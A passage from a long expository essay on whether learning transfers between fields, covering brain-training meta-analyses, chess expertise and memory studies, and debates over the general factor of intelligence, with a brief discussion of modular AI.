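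The main conclusion holds without the rule. Among samples with active control groups, the average effect was only 0.04 before correcting for publication bias. Pooling all 134 of those samples directly gave 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.07. The top of that range is equivalent to about one IQ point.

The benefit to other memory tasks remained after both corrections, but it may not come from a larger working memory. Rodas, Asimakopoulou and Greene (2024) note in *Can we enhance working memory?* that some researchers attribute it to the tests' similarity to the training. Sala and colleagues take this view too. People with more working memory tend to reason better, so if training had enlarged it, their reasoning should also have improved.

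Researchers have also looked for real-world benefits in sport. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* (Fransen, 2024) describes a review of commercial training devices that found only one trial with a sporting outcome. In that trial, nine footballers practised with a program called Neurotracker and seven others did a different activity. Coaches rated the Neurotracker group as more improved at passing, but not at dribbling or shooting. With so few players, one favourable result out of three is weak evidence that the training helped.

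### The reply from cognitive-training researchers

In 2019 a group of 48 researchers, led by C. Shawn Green, argued that each kind of training will have its own pattern of effects. On this view, averaging the effects of chess, music and memory exercises is as uninformative as averaging the effects of all medicines. Gobet and Sala answer that they tested for such differences and found no more than chance would produce.

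To show how misleading chance can be, they borrow a table of 30 simulated studies on job satisfaction and commitment to an employer. A computer generated all the results from a single true correlation of 0.33 and assigned the organisations' sizes at random. The correlations still range from −0.10 to 0.56, and they are statistically significant in 83% of the studies of large organisations but only half of those of small ones. A reader who didn't know the data were simulated could easily invent a theory to explain the difference. The warning is a good one, but a failure to detect differences is weak evidence when there are few trials, and only three of the chess samples had an active control group.

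Some of the same researchers have since attributed the mixed results to missing control groups, small samples and short training in the trials (Joessel, Denkinger and colleagues, 2025, *Methods for a fully online automated cognitive training study on Prolific*). About two-thirds of the trials in recent reviews had fewer than 25 people in each group, and nearly half provided ten hours of training or less.

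Leaving out active controls makes training look better than it is, so it can't explain why far transfer is absent. Small samples are a more serious problem, perhaps more serious than Joessel and colleagues allow. They calculate that 25 people per group are enough to detect an effect of 0.3, while Sala and colleagues put the number at about 175. Testing people before training reduces the number needed, but 25 would be enough only if scores before and after correlated at about 0.93, and few mental tests are that stable. A single small trial therefore proves little either way, but a meta-analysis can combine many of them, which is how Sala and colleagues ruled out all but a very small average effect.

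The objection that the training was too short is stronger. Joessel and colleagues report that longer programmes tend to have larger effects, and ten hours is far less than people spend learning a profession.

Another possibility is that training works only for some people. Pahor, Seitz and Jaeggi (2022), in *Near transfer to an unrelated N-back task*, tested whether improvement on dissimilar tasks (far transfer) depends on improvement on similar ones (near transfer). Participants practised matching items to earlier ones, and their improvement on an untrained version of this exercise statistically accounted for the effect of training on a reasoning test. This may mean that training helps reasoning when people learn something broader than the exercise. But the experimenters could randomly assign people to training but not to improvement, so people who tried harder on every test could produce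 the same pattern. *Who benefits from brain training?* announces a study that aims to recruit 30,000 volunteers, which should be enough to identify any group that benefits.

### Schooling, programming and reading

School lasts far longer than any training programme, and there is good evidence that it raises test scores. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people and found that each extra year of education raised IQ scores by roughly 1 to 5 points. Clever children tend to stay at school longer, so the analysis included only studies that could separate this tendency from the effect of school. Some compared people who had the same test score before going on to different amounts of schooling. Others compared people schooled before and after a government raised the school-leaving age, or children born just before and just after the cut-off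 date for starting school. All three methods showed a benefit.

Sala and colleagues call the effect of education on general ability modest but fairly consistent, and think it makes large gains from a few weeks of training hard to believe. The effect is still a kind of far transfer, since few schools teach the puzzles in IQ tests. But scores can rise without general ability improving. Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary had earlier studied about 1,100 Scots who took a mental test at age 11 and other tests at about 70. The results best fit the idea that education had improved particular skills rather than the general factor the tests have in common. School also teaches children to read carefully, sort things into categories and sit through a test, all of which IQ tests also involve.

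Learning to program seems to have a larger effect. Ronny Scherer and two colleagues combined 105 studies in 2019 and reported average effects of 0.75 on closely related skills and 0.47 on more distant ones, including mathematics, creative thinking and reasoning. An effect of 0.47 would be about seven IQ points, much more than the results for memory training. The effect of music lessons fell sharply when the comparison pupils did another activity, so how much of this gain is due to programming depends on what the comparison pupils in these studies were doing. The improvement in mathematics fits Thorndike and Woodworth's theory well, because programming and mathematics both use variables, conditions and step-by-step procedures. The improvement in creative thinking is harder to explain with their theory.

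A large American trial shows more clearly how one school subject can help with another. The Model of Reading Engagement, or MORE, teaches young children to read through science and social studies and helps them organise what they learn into general frameworks. Researchers randomly assigned 30 schools to teach it or carry on as usual. Because of the pandemic, all schools received the third-grade lessons, so the trial compared three years of the programme with one. In *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement*, Gilbert and Kim (2026) analysed 2,073 of the pupils. The programme raised reading scores in third grade by 0.13 and mathematics scores in fourth grade by 0.14, although it taught no mathematics and had ended 14 months before the mathematics tests.

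Gilbert and Kim then estimated how much of the gain in mathematics came through reading. Among pupils in the same group who were otherwise similar, those who scored one standard deviation higher in reading scored 0.56 higher in mathematics a year later. The part that passes through reading is therefore

$$0.13 \times 0.56 \approx 0.07$$

or about half of 0.14. They call this evidence consistent with such a route rather than proof of it. The schools got the programme at random, but individual pupils didn't become better readers at random, and some other difference between them, such as general intelligence, could raise both scores. The overall effect on mathematics doesn't depend on this assumption.

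The mathematics test also requires reading. The published fourth-grade state questions include no bare arithmetic. In one, a cafeteria manager orders 1,251 cartons of milk on Monday, which is 879 more than on Thursday, and pupils must find Thursday's order. A child who reads "more" and adds the numbers will get it wrong, however good her arithmetic. Half of this far transfer therefore looks much like the shared elements of 1901, with reading as the shared skill. Gilbert and Kim don't know what accounts for the rest. They found no sign that it came from greater enjoyment of reading or better social and emotional skills, and suggest working memory and problem solving among other possibilities.

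### Can people be general learners if skills rarely transfer?

An ability to learn can be general without being trainable, so the training studies don't show that people lack one. Running a spreadsheet doesn't make a computer's processor any faster, yet the same processor can run many other programs. Similarly, Sala and colleagues think that people who excel in several fields usually do so because they learn faster, not because learning one field helped them with another.

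The trials also start late, when adults in both the trained group and the control group can already read, count and follow instructions, skills they use in almost everything they learn. A trial can therefore measure only what another ten or twenty hours of practice adds. Sala and colleagues also used only tests given straight after training. These measure what people can already do, not how quickly they would learn a new subject over the following year. A chess course could in principle help someone learn law faster without raising her score on a reasoning test that week.

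The evidence suggests that people can't easily reuse in one field what they learned in another. Broad skills such as reading carry over to other subjects, but most expertise doesn't, and people often fail to apply a suitable idea unless someone points it out. Most of the children in Kolkata had learned arithmetic both at school and at work, but many still couldn't do on paper the kind of calculation they did for customers every day.

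## Are experts better only within their own field?

Experts with far more training than the children in Kolkata can also depend heavily on a problem being familiar. Researchers have studied chess players more than any other such experts, because official ratings measure chess skill precisely and anyone can replay the games.

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters considered about as many moves as weaker players did, but better ones. Masters could also rebuild a position almost perfectly after looking at it for five seconds. To find out whether they had excellent memories or just knew a lot about chess, Chase and Simon (*Perception in Chess*, 1973) tested a master, a good club player and a beginner on positions from real games and on boards where the same pieces stood on random squares.

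After one look at real chess positions with about 25 pieces, the master put about 16 in the right place, the club player eight and the beginner four. On the scrambled boards, all three did worse than the beginner had done on the real ones, and the master did no better than the others.

### How practice becomes skill

Chase and Simon concluded that a master sees familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks. Short-term memory holds perhaps five items, so a player who remembers chunks of four or five pieces can recall more than 20 pieces instead of five. To find these chunks, Chase and Simon timed the players as they rebuilt each position and treated a pause of two seconds or more as the boundary between two chunks.

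Chunks also help a player choose a move. Chassy and Gobet (2011) explain in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* that, with practice, players learn to associate some patterns with moves that tend to be good when those patterns appear. A master can therefore "see" a promising move before calculating anything. Estimates of the number of chunks a grandmaster needs range from 10,000 to 300,000. Some chess knowledge is useful in only one position. Chassy and Gobet compared 76,562 games with a database of known openings and estimated that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves.

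Later experiments showed that strong players do remember scrambled boards a little better than weak players, probably because even a random board contains a few familiar patterns by chance. Of the studies that tested this, only Chase and Simon's did not find the advantage. Chess skill also involves more than recognition. When a position is complicated and there is time to think, strong players search more possibilities than weak ones.

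### From seven digits to 79

If expert memory comes from practice with particular material, an ordinary person should be able to acquire it. In Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, the psychologist Ericsson recalls that he and Chase recruited Steve Faloon because Faloon was a typical undergraduate. Someone read him random digits at one per second, and he repeated them in order. The next list was one digit longer if he was right and one digit shorter if he made a mistake. He began with a span of seven digits, which is about average. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) reports that he reached 79 after more than 230 hours of practice.

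*A Mnemonic System for Digit Span* (Chase and Ericsson, 1979) explains how Faloon memorized digits. He was a good long-distance runner, and he turned groups of digits into running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When a group made no sense as a time, he used an age or a date, so 893 became 89.3, the age of a very old man.

This trick alone couldn't have taken Faloon to 79 digits. If he could hold seven items and each was a group of four digits, his limit would have been 28. He also planned in advance how to arrange the groups into larger groups, and used each group's place in the arrangement as a cue for recalling it. Another volunteer invented an elaborate code of dates and times of day but never planned an arrangement, and she got stuck at about 18 digits. The researchers taught Faloon's whole system to a second runner, who improved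 faster than Faloon had.

After Faloon had practiced with digits for three months, the researchers gave him letters instead, and his span fell to about six consonants. His short-term memory hadn't grown, and the running times he had used to remember digits didn't help him with letters.

But other people could use the same general method. Ericsson (1988), in *Skilled Memory and Expertise*, argues that it also accounts for the memory of an exceptional waiter and a chess master, and mentions researchers in Berlin who trained groups of young and old people to remember very long lists of digits. All of these people drew on something familiar and used cues to recall what they had memorized, though each could remember only a narrow range of material this well.

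### Specialists within chess

Experts can be specialised even within their own field. Chess players, for example, usually study a few openings in depth. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2009), in *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, gave players positions from openings they specialised in and from others. In their own openings, players remembered positions and solved problems about as well as players one standard deviation stronger. That is a gap of 200 rating points, enough for the stronger player to win about three games in four. Players also considered fewer lines of play and looked further ahead in their own openings than in others.

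This effect is large, but experts keep most of their advantage. A grandmaster is about five standard deviations above the average rated player. If she plays one standard deviation worse in an unfamiliar opening, she still plays at master level.

Knowledge can also hinder experts. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, showed strong chess players a position and asked for the shortest way to win. The position contained a famous five-move checkmate that young players learn early and a less familiar three-move one. Players who missed the shorter checkmate then saw almost the same position, with one bishop moved so that only the three-move checkmate worked. Weaker players saw only this second version.

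| Players | Number | Found the short checkmate when the famous one was also possible | Found it when the famous one was impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 6 | 100% | not tested |
| International masters | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 8 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 8 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C (average) | 8 | not tested | 0% |

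All the strong players noticed the famous checkmate first. They then spent several more seconds looking for a shorter one, and most failed to find it. The masters did about as well as players three standard deviations weaker who weren't distracted by the famous solution. Twelve other experts had guessed, on average, that 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter checkmate, but none did.

The grandmasters weren't held back at all, so expertise doesn't simply make people rigid. The researchers suggest that grandmasters know the less familiar pattern well enough to think of it in those few extra seconds. The samples were small and this experiment used a single position, but an earlier chess study also found that its two strongest players were the exceptions.

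### Doctors and other professionals

Chess is unusually self-contained, so its experts might be unusually narrow. *Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) collects examples from other professions. Neurologists diagnose heart cases poorly. Radiologists, who spend their days searching images for small abnormalities, were no better than other people at finding Waldo in *Where's Waldo?* pictures. In one study, surgeons' scores on a keyhole surgery simulator were unrelated to their years of practice or the number of keyhole operations they had done. Only earlier practice on that simulator predicted their scores.

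The last result may reflect the simulator more than the surgeons, since another study found that simulator scores were a poor guide to performance on patients. And a neurologist who does badly on heart cases does badly by a specialist's standards. She would presumably still do better than an equally intelligent person who hadn't been to medical school.

Doctors' results can vary a great deal even within one specialty. Researchers in medical education call this case specificity, meaning that success on one case predicts little about success on the next. It seems to suggest that there is hardly any such thing as a generally good diagnostician, but a single case is a very short test. Suppose that doctors' scores on any two cases correlate at only $r = 0.2$. The expected correlation between their total scores on two sets of $n$ cases is

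$$\frac{nr}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

With 20 cases in each set, the correlation is $4/4.8$, or about 0.83. Some doctors would then be reliably better than others across a wide range of cases, although we couldn't tell this from any single case. These doctors might reason better in general, or they might have learned about more illnesses, and we can't tell which from the correlation.

### Intelligence and breadth among experts

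Experts in science and mathematics tend to score well on intelligence tests, but that might only be because universities select students partly by their results on similar tests. Chess is a useful check because chess clubs don't select members this way. Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues (2017), in *Checking the “Academic Selection” argument*, combined studies of chess players and found that chess players also outscored people who didn't play. Since chess lessons seem to do little for general ability, the more likely explanation is that people who reason well are more inclined to take up chess or persist with it.

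Among chess players the connection is weaker. In 2016 Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues combined earlier studies and found a correlation of about 0.24 between chess skill and scores on reasoning tests. Because $0.24^2 \approx 0.06$, differences in reasoning account for only about 6% of the variation in skill. The correlation was even lower among stronger players, perhaps partly because people who reason poorly seldom become strong players, so reasoning scores vary less within that group. Intelligence could therefore matter a good deal for becoming an expert even if it explains little of the difference in skill between experts.

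A few people reach the top of more than one field. Emanuel Lasker was world chess champion for 27 years and also proved an important theorem in algebra. Herbert Simon, who helped develop the theory of chunks, won the highest awards in both computer science and economics. Simon studied the same question in every field he entered, which was how people make decisions with limited time and knowledge. It is harder to see what Lasker's chess and algebra had in common. Such people prove that high achievement in several fields is possible, but we can't tell from famous examples how many others could have managed it.

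Many top performers have also practised something else seriously without becoming eminent at it. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed data on 34,839 leading athletes, scientists, musicians and chess players. World-class athletes had on average played two other sports for nine years when young. They had practised their main sport less than athletes who only reached national level, and had improved more slowly at first. Nobel laureates had studied or worked in more fields than winners of national science awards. Operas tended to be more successful if the composer had written more works of all kinds, but less successful if he had already written many in the same genre.

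The difference in breadth between the very best and those just below them was about half a standard deviation:

| Field | Effect size for practice in other disciplines |
|---|---|
| Athletics | 0.51 |
| Science | 0.58 |
| Music | 0.39 |
| Chess | no data |

Critics think that the way people get into such samples could have produced some of these patterns. Michel Nivard, a researcher quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), objects to the review's claim that the best adults had performed worse than their rivals when young. He points out that in the population as a whole, people who perform better early also tend to perform better as adults. Güllich and colleagues agree on this point, reporting that athletes who reach international junior championships have about 49 times the odds of others of reaching senior ones. Most senior stars come from the athletes who didn't reach those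 junior championships only because that group contains over 99% of young athletes.

Selecting only the best athletes can make a slow start seem to lead to a better finish, as a pair of dice shows. One die stands for an athlete's early performance and the other for adult performance, so neither affects the other. Among athletes whose two numbers add up to at least 10, those who rolled a 4 for early performance all have a 6 as adults, those who rolled a 5 average 5.5, and those who rolled a 6 average only 5. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* describes similar effects of selection in simulations and in data from chess and athletics.

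Dice like these are a fair model if early success helps people stay in a sport or get noticed, but a poor one if researchers choose people by adult performance alone, because the two dice would then remain unrelated. Güllich and colleagues sorted athletes by adult results, so the objection may not explain everything they found, but it does make the size of the effects hard to trust.

Breadth could also help without any transfer between fields. Güllich and colleagues offer three possible explanations: varied practice might make people more flexible thinkers and better learners, people who try several fields may be more likely to find one that suits them, or they may be less likely to burn out or get injured. Only the first involves transfer. These explanations can't yet be separated using the data. Nobel laureates may also simply have had more energy and talent than their colleagues, enough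 for hobbies as well as a career.

### An archipelago of experts

Kilov thinks the research on experts should change our idea of general intelligence. He is replying to David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who argued in 2025 that intelligence means doing "more with less". Their example is the inverse-square law, a single idea that explains gravity, electric force and the fading of sound. They wouldn't count "vast assemblages of diverse calculators" as intelligent, however many problems the calculators could solve.

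Kilov answers that most human thinking would fail that standard too. People rarely notice analogies unprompted, as the fortress and tumour experiments showed, and they need to know a field before they can apply an analogy in it. Experts look flexible mainly because they have met so many situations before. He argues that if we still call people intelligent, then to be consistent we must also call an AI intelligent if it is made of millions of specialised modules, each excellent at one thing and barely connected to the rest. He calls such an AI an archipelago of experts. He accepts that people sometimes carry a deep idea from one field to another, but thinks this is uncommon.

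Much of Kilov's evidence is sound, though he sometimes makes experts look less adaptable than they are. He writes that less experienced chess players found the better solutions that experts missed, but the study he cites, by Bilalić and colleagues, found the opposite. The strongest players did best, and everyone tested below candidate master missed the shorter checkmate. Kilov also cites a study in which changing the rules of bridge disrupted experts more than novices, but the experts still played the new game better than the novices did.

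Kilov's account of Garry Kasparov has a similar weakness. Kasparov beat an opponent 4–0 in ordinary chess, but only drew 3–3 with him a month later when both used computers. Kilov infers that Kasparov's strength lay in recognising patterns and calculating quickly. But the computers took over the calculating, while Kasparov still had all his stored patterns. The draw therefore suggests that calculation had been a large part of his advantage, though six games are only weak evidence.

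Kilov also suggests that scientists who make one breakthrough after another may just be lucky. If 10,000 people each toss a coin 20 times, he says, about ten will get 15 or more heads. The correct number is about 207, which makes his point stronger. But luck in making discoveries wouldn't determine how many sciences a person can learn.

The larger problem is that Kilov describes what experts know but says little about how they learned it. None of the experts in these studies started with their specialised knowledge. Faloon had to invent his system of remembering digits as running times, and chess experts had to learn their 100,000 opening moves. A person who can learn chess patterns, symptoms or tax law, depending on what she studies, has a general ability to learn, even if all the knowledge she gains is specialised. Some evidence also suggests that this ability is unusual among primates.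 Krakauer and his co-authors cite experiments in which people picked up a task in minutes from spoken instructions, while other primates needed long training by trial and error.

So the comparison with AI depends on where the modules come from. If engineers must build a new one for every new task, the archipelago could do a huge number of things and still be unable to learn any others. If it could build its own modules from a little instruction and practice, it would have the ability to learn new tasks, which the studies of experts leave out.

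Studies of expertise leave out whether experts could have excelled in another field, mostly because of how researchers study expertise. Ullén, Hambrick and Mosing (2016) describe the approach that Ericsson helped to establish, which measures experts on standard tasks typical of their field. Researchers can use it to find out why a chess master is good at chess, but not whether she could have become a surgeon, because nobody trained her as one.

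People who master several fields are rare, but that doesn't prove that few people could. If mastery takes ten years of full-time work, a 40-year career has room for four fields at most, and employers usually pay more for a fourth decade of experience in one field. A fairer test would be to teach people ten unrelated fields that are new to them, spend the same number of hours on each, and record how quickly they improve. In the digit-span studies, researchers started with ordinary people and tracked their progress session by session, but they taught them only one skill.

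## Why do people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others?

Schools mark the same pupils in several subjects, so their marks can show whether pupils who do well in one subject tend to do well in others. Spearman's *General Intelligence* (1904) compared how boys at an English preparatory school ranked in four subjects, in musical talent and in telling apart two notes of nearly the same pitch. A correlation of 1 would mean that two rankings matched perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated. All fifteen correlations between pairs of these six measures were positive.

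| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

The correlation of 0.67 between French and English results means that English results account for about 45% of the variation in French results, because the shared variance is the square of the correlation ($0.67^2 \approx 0.45$). People often misread such numbers. Spearman explained in a footnote that the square is what matters, but some popular accounts of his work still give 67%.

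### Extracting a general factor

Spearman thought that each result reflected one ability common to all subjects and another specific to that subject. If so, the correlation between any two tests $i$ and $j$ should be

$$r_{ij} = l_i \times l_j$$

where $l_i$, called the loading, is the correlation between test $i$ and the common ability. This can be checked. Dividing the correlations for classics by those for French should give the same number whichever third subject we use. With English the answer is 1.16, with mathematics 1.04, with pitch 1.02 and with music 1.11. Spearman considered the regularity of his table far too great to be chance.

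After correcting for measurement error, he also made the bolder claim that general intelligence and a general ability to discriminate between sensations were the same thing. But his corrected correlation for 24 village children was slightly above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation and a sign of how rough such estimates are with so few children.

A common method today is to have a computer find the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their variation as possible. Suppose that four tests all correlate with each other at 0.5. Put each test on a scale where its variance is 1, so the total variance is 4. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, and since the tests are interchangeable, each gets a weight of ½. The weighted sum then has a variance of 1 from the tests themselves and 1.5 from the correlations between them. Its share of the total is

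$$\frac{1 + 3 \times 0.5}{4} = 62.5\%$$

This weighted sum is the first principal component. If the tests were unrelated, it would account for only 25% of the variance. Factor analysis, a stricter method, leaves out the variance unique to each test. In this example, it gives each test a loading of about 0.71, and the general factor accounts for 50% of the variance. A percentage for g therefore means little unless we know which method produced it.

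### How widely the pattern holds

The psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 data sets for *Human cognitive abilities* (1993). Tests of similar skills tend to correlate more closely than g alone would predict, so Carroll arranged abilities in three layers, with many narrow ones at the bottom, a few broad ones such as memory and visual perception in the middle, and g at the top. *Revisiting Carroll's Survey of Factor-Analytic Studies* applied newer methods to some of his data and found that he had probably identified too many broad abilities, most of which added little to what g already explained.

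Most of the countries in Carroll's survey were Western, according to the list in *Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities*. In *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations*, Warne and Burningham (2019) looked for the same pattern elsewhere, using 97 samples from 52,340 people. Their first analysis found a single factor in 71 samples. Most of the other 26 produced several correlated factors, and a second analysis found a single higher-level factor in 23 of them, bringing the total to 94 of the 97 samples. In the first analysis, the first factor explained 45.9% of the variance on average, which is similar to the figure in Western countries. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* reports that all 55 correlations between 11 tests were positive among 217 adults in Ecuador.

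The similar percentages are less impressive than they look. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), gave five imaginary tests random positive correlations and repeated this a thousand times. On average, a single factor explained 47% of the variance. Any set of tests that all correlate positively will produce a general factor, as a matter of algebra. Shalizi also got one from data on cars, where it roughly matched the car's size. Bigger cars weigh more, cost more and have more powerful engines, and "size" summarises those measurements rather than naming a part of the car.

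Test designers can also strengthen the factor by leaving out tests that don't fit. When Shalizi dropped the worst of five random tests, the factor's share rose from 56% to 68%. This can't be the whole explanation, since some of the non-Western data came from researchers who doubted that g existed and had no reason to exclude tests that didn't fit. Shalizi's simulation also began with positive correlations, which are what needs explaining. Fradera (2018), in *New cross-cultural analysis suggests that “general intelligence” is a human universal*, cautions that even if every non-Western data set has one factor, it doesn't have to be the same factor in all of them.

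### Different causes, same correlations

The simplest explanation is that people differ in one ability that affects how well they do on every mental test. Psychologists have suggested that this ability is mental energy, speed of thought or working memory. In the example with four tests, the correlations would all be 0.5 if half of the variation in each score came from this ability and the rest from something specific to that test.

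The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that no such ability is necessary. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), he used dice to represent small, separate mental processes. He and his students threw 145 dice for each of 36 imaginary boys and added up different selections to give each boy ten test scores. Some dice counted in several tests, but none counted in more than five of the ten. The scores still passed the statistical check that Spearman used to detect a general factor.

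Eight dice are enough to reproduce the example with four tests.

| Die | Test A | Test B | Test C | Test D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | |
| 2 | yes | yes | | yes |
| 3 | yes | | yes | yes |
| 4 | | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | yes | | | |
| 6 | | yes | | |
| 7 | | | yes | |
| 8 | | | | yes |

Each imaginary person throws all eight dice, and their score on each test is the sum of the four dice that count in it. Thomson's formula for the correlation between two tests is the number of dice they share divided by $\sqrt{n_1 n_2}$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of dice in each. Any two of these tests share two dice, so the correlation is $2/\sqrt{4 \times 4} = 0.5$. The first component again accounts for 62.5% of the variance, although the dice are independent and no die counts in all four tests.

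The dice also show why people misread correlations. Tests A and B have half their dice in common, yet one score predicts only a quarter of the variation in the other. Both fractions can be called shared variance, and Tredoux (2025) distinguishes them in *A Gaggle of g's*. On this model, Spearman's correlation of 0.67 would mean that French and English had about two-thirds of their causes in common, even though results in one predicted only 45% of the variation in the other.

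Tredoux sides with Spearman in the wider dispute. In Thomson's later theory, each test draws at random on a large pool of processes, any of which can help with any test. Tredoux objects that such a pool is just general ability divided into parts. He also points out that the steps of a hard problem depend on each other, so something must coordinate the processes. The first objection is a good one against the later theory, but it doesn't apply to dice that count in only some of the tests. Thomson himself warned against concluding that general ability was a fiction, since he had shown only that the correlations couldn't settle whether it was real.

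Different mental tests seem bound to share some processes. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* notes that it appears impossible to design a test that measures only one thing. An arithmetic word problem requires reading, for example, and most tests require people to remember the instructions. In 2016 Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway developed this idea into process overlap theory. As *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* explains, they think tests draw on general processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, more often than on specialised ones, and that g emerges from this overlap. Someone who loses track of the question will get it wrong however large her vocabulary is, so a weakness in one general process lowers her scores on many tests.

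Abilities could also start out unrelated and become correlated as children grow up. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed this in 2006. A child who reads well learns more words, which makes lessons in science easier to follow, and what she learns there helps her understand harder books. Suppose that each of four abilities ends up at

$$x_i = K_i + 0.16 \sum_{j \ne i} x_j$$

where $x_i$ is the final level of ability $i$ and $K_i$ is the level it would have reached alone. Even if the four values of $K$ are completely independent, the final abilities correlate at about 0.5. One general ability, eight dice and four abilities that help each other therefore all produce the same table of correlations and the same first component.

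Carroll favoured the idea of a real general ability, but he asked whether g might be "merely a mathematical artifact" (quoted in McGrew, 2023, *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*). The answer makes little difference to an employer or a school, because the score is useful either way. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* lists academic results, job performance, income and health among the things it predicts.

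### What would tell the explanations apart

Researchers need to see what happens when one part of the mind changes.

| Explanation | If training improves something | If injury destroys part of the brain |
|---|---|---|
| One general ability | All scores rise if the ability itself has grown | Damage to the system behind the ability lowers all scores |
| Many small processes | Scores rise on tests that use the trained processes | If the processes lie evenly across the brain, the amount of damage matters and the place doesn't |
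| Process overlap | Training a general process raises many scores | Damage to general processes lowers many scores, and damage to specialised ones lowers few |
| Mutual reinforcement | Other abilities improve gradually | An adult can lose one ability and keep the others |

Attempts to raise general ability by training have mostly failed, but all of these explanations allow for abilities that are hard to train. Studies that follow people over time are more informative. In 2017 Rogier Kievit and colleagues reported on 785 people aged 14 to 25 who took vocabulary and reasoning tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who began with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and those who began as better reasoners gained more vocabulary. Mutual reinforcement predicts this result. However, the study was not an experiment, so something else, such as a better school, could have improved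 both.

### General and specialised parts of the brain

The neuroscientist John Duncan has spent decades looking for brain regions that people use in many kinds of task. In 2013 he, Evelina Fedorenko and Nancy Kanwisher scanned people's brains during easy and hard versions of seven tasks, including arithmetic and remembering locations. Many of the same regions in the frontal and parietal lobes became more active in the harder version of each task. Duncan calls them the multiple-demand network.

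A region can be active during a task without being necessary for it, but studies of brain injury can help show which regions are necessary. In 2010 Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and others tested 80 patients with damage to limited areas of the brain. They estimated how well each patient had reasoned before the injury and compared this with their score on a reasoning test afterward. The more of the multiple-demand network a patient had lost, the larger the drop in reasoning, while damage elsewhere didn't predict a drop. A 2018 study compared the network with nearby regions that respond mainly to language. Damage to the language regions predicted trouble producing words quickly, but not a loss of reasoning.

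The location of the damage mattered, which is evidence against the idea that the processes behind reasoning are spread evenly across the brain. The results are equally consistent with a single general ability and with process overlap, because a network that is active in seven tasks may perform the same function in all of them or several different functions.

Other regions are much more specialised. One area on the underside of the brain responds far more strongly to faces than to other objects, and people with damage there may be unable to recognise their own families by sight but still reason normally. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men who had lost most of their grammar after brain damage. They could no longer reliably tell who did what to whom in a sentence, but they could still do arithmetic, including problems with brackets. So the brain has both general and specialised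 regions.

An injury can damage one mental skill and spare another, even when people who are good at one tend to be good at the other. In the Ecuadorian study, tests of word knowledge such as pronunciation had especially high loadings on g. Yet people can often still pronounce unusual words after an injury that has damaged their reasoning, which is why Woolgar's team could use reading aloud to estimate how well patients had reasoned before. People who reason well probably learn more words over the years and keep them, even if the two skills depend on different parts of the brain. This supports the neuroscientist Tal Yarkoni's argument, in a blog post, that g is a poor guide to how the brain works (Yarkoni, in *what the general factor of intelligence is and isn’t*).

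### Why g says little about the species

Yudkowsky compares using g in debates about general intelligence to a mistake an early aircraft designer might have made. Pigeons differ in speed and in how tightly they turn, and measuring enough of them might reveal a general factor of flying ability that helps predict which ones win races. But the designer needed to know how birds stay in the air at all. All healthy pigeons can do that, so the differences between them wouldn't explain it. Similarly, g wouldn't change if everyone could suddenly learn twice as many fields, as long as the gaps between people on each test stayed the same.

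A strong general factor doesn't require a versatile mind. Fradera mentions research that found one in other mammals, from primates to mice. A mouse that is quicker than other mice at several laboratory tasks may be healthier, calmer or better at paying attention, but it can still learn only a small range of things. Researchers have also found a general factor in AI models' benchmark scores.

Still, g is some evidence that human abilities aren't all separate. If people had an independent mechanism for each field, with its own genes and development, we would expect most correlations between fields to be close to zero. The positive correlations show that the fields share at least some causes. But many of those causes have nothing to do with a general ability to learn. Childhood illness, poor nutrition or bad schools could lower a person's results in everything, even if each field had its own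 mechanism.

Suppose we would almost certainly see positive correlations between test scores if people had a general ability to learn, and would have an even chance of seeing them if people had only specialised abilities. Seeing them should then double the odds in favour of a general ability. Someone who started with odds of one to one would move to two to one, which is far from conclusive. These numbers are only illustrative, but the more ways separate abilities can become correlated, the weaker the evidence for a general ability.

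Duncan's network is more relevant than g to how general human intelligence is, because it concerns what happens in each person's brain rather than how people differ. People use at least some of the same brain regions for tasks as different as arithmetic and remembering locations. But macaques appear to have a similar network, so the network alone can't explain why people learn so many more fields than other primates do.

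## Does human versatility come from a general ability, special instincts or culture?

Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until the last two centuries most people couldn't read. An instinct for reading has therefore had almost no chance to evolve, yet most children learn to read within a few years of starting school. Some go on to fly aircraft or prove theorems. Chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third the size of ours, learn to crack nuts with stones and fish for termites with sticks, but none has learned to do anything like reading, flying aircraft or proving theorems.

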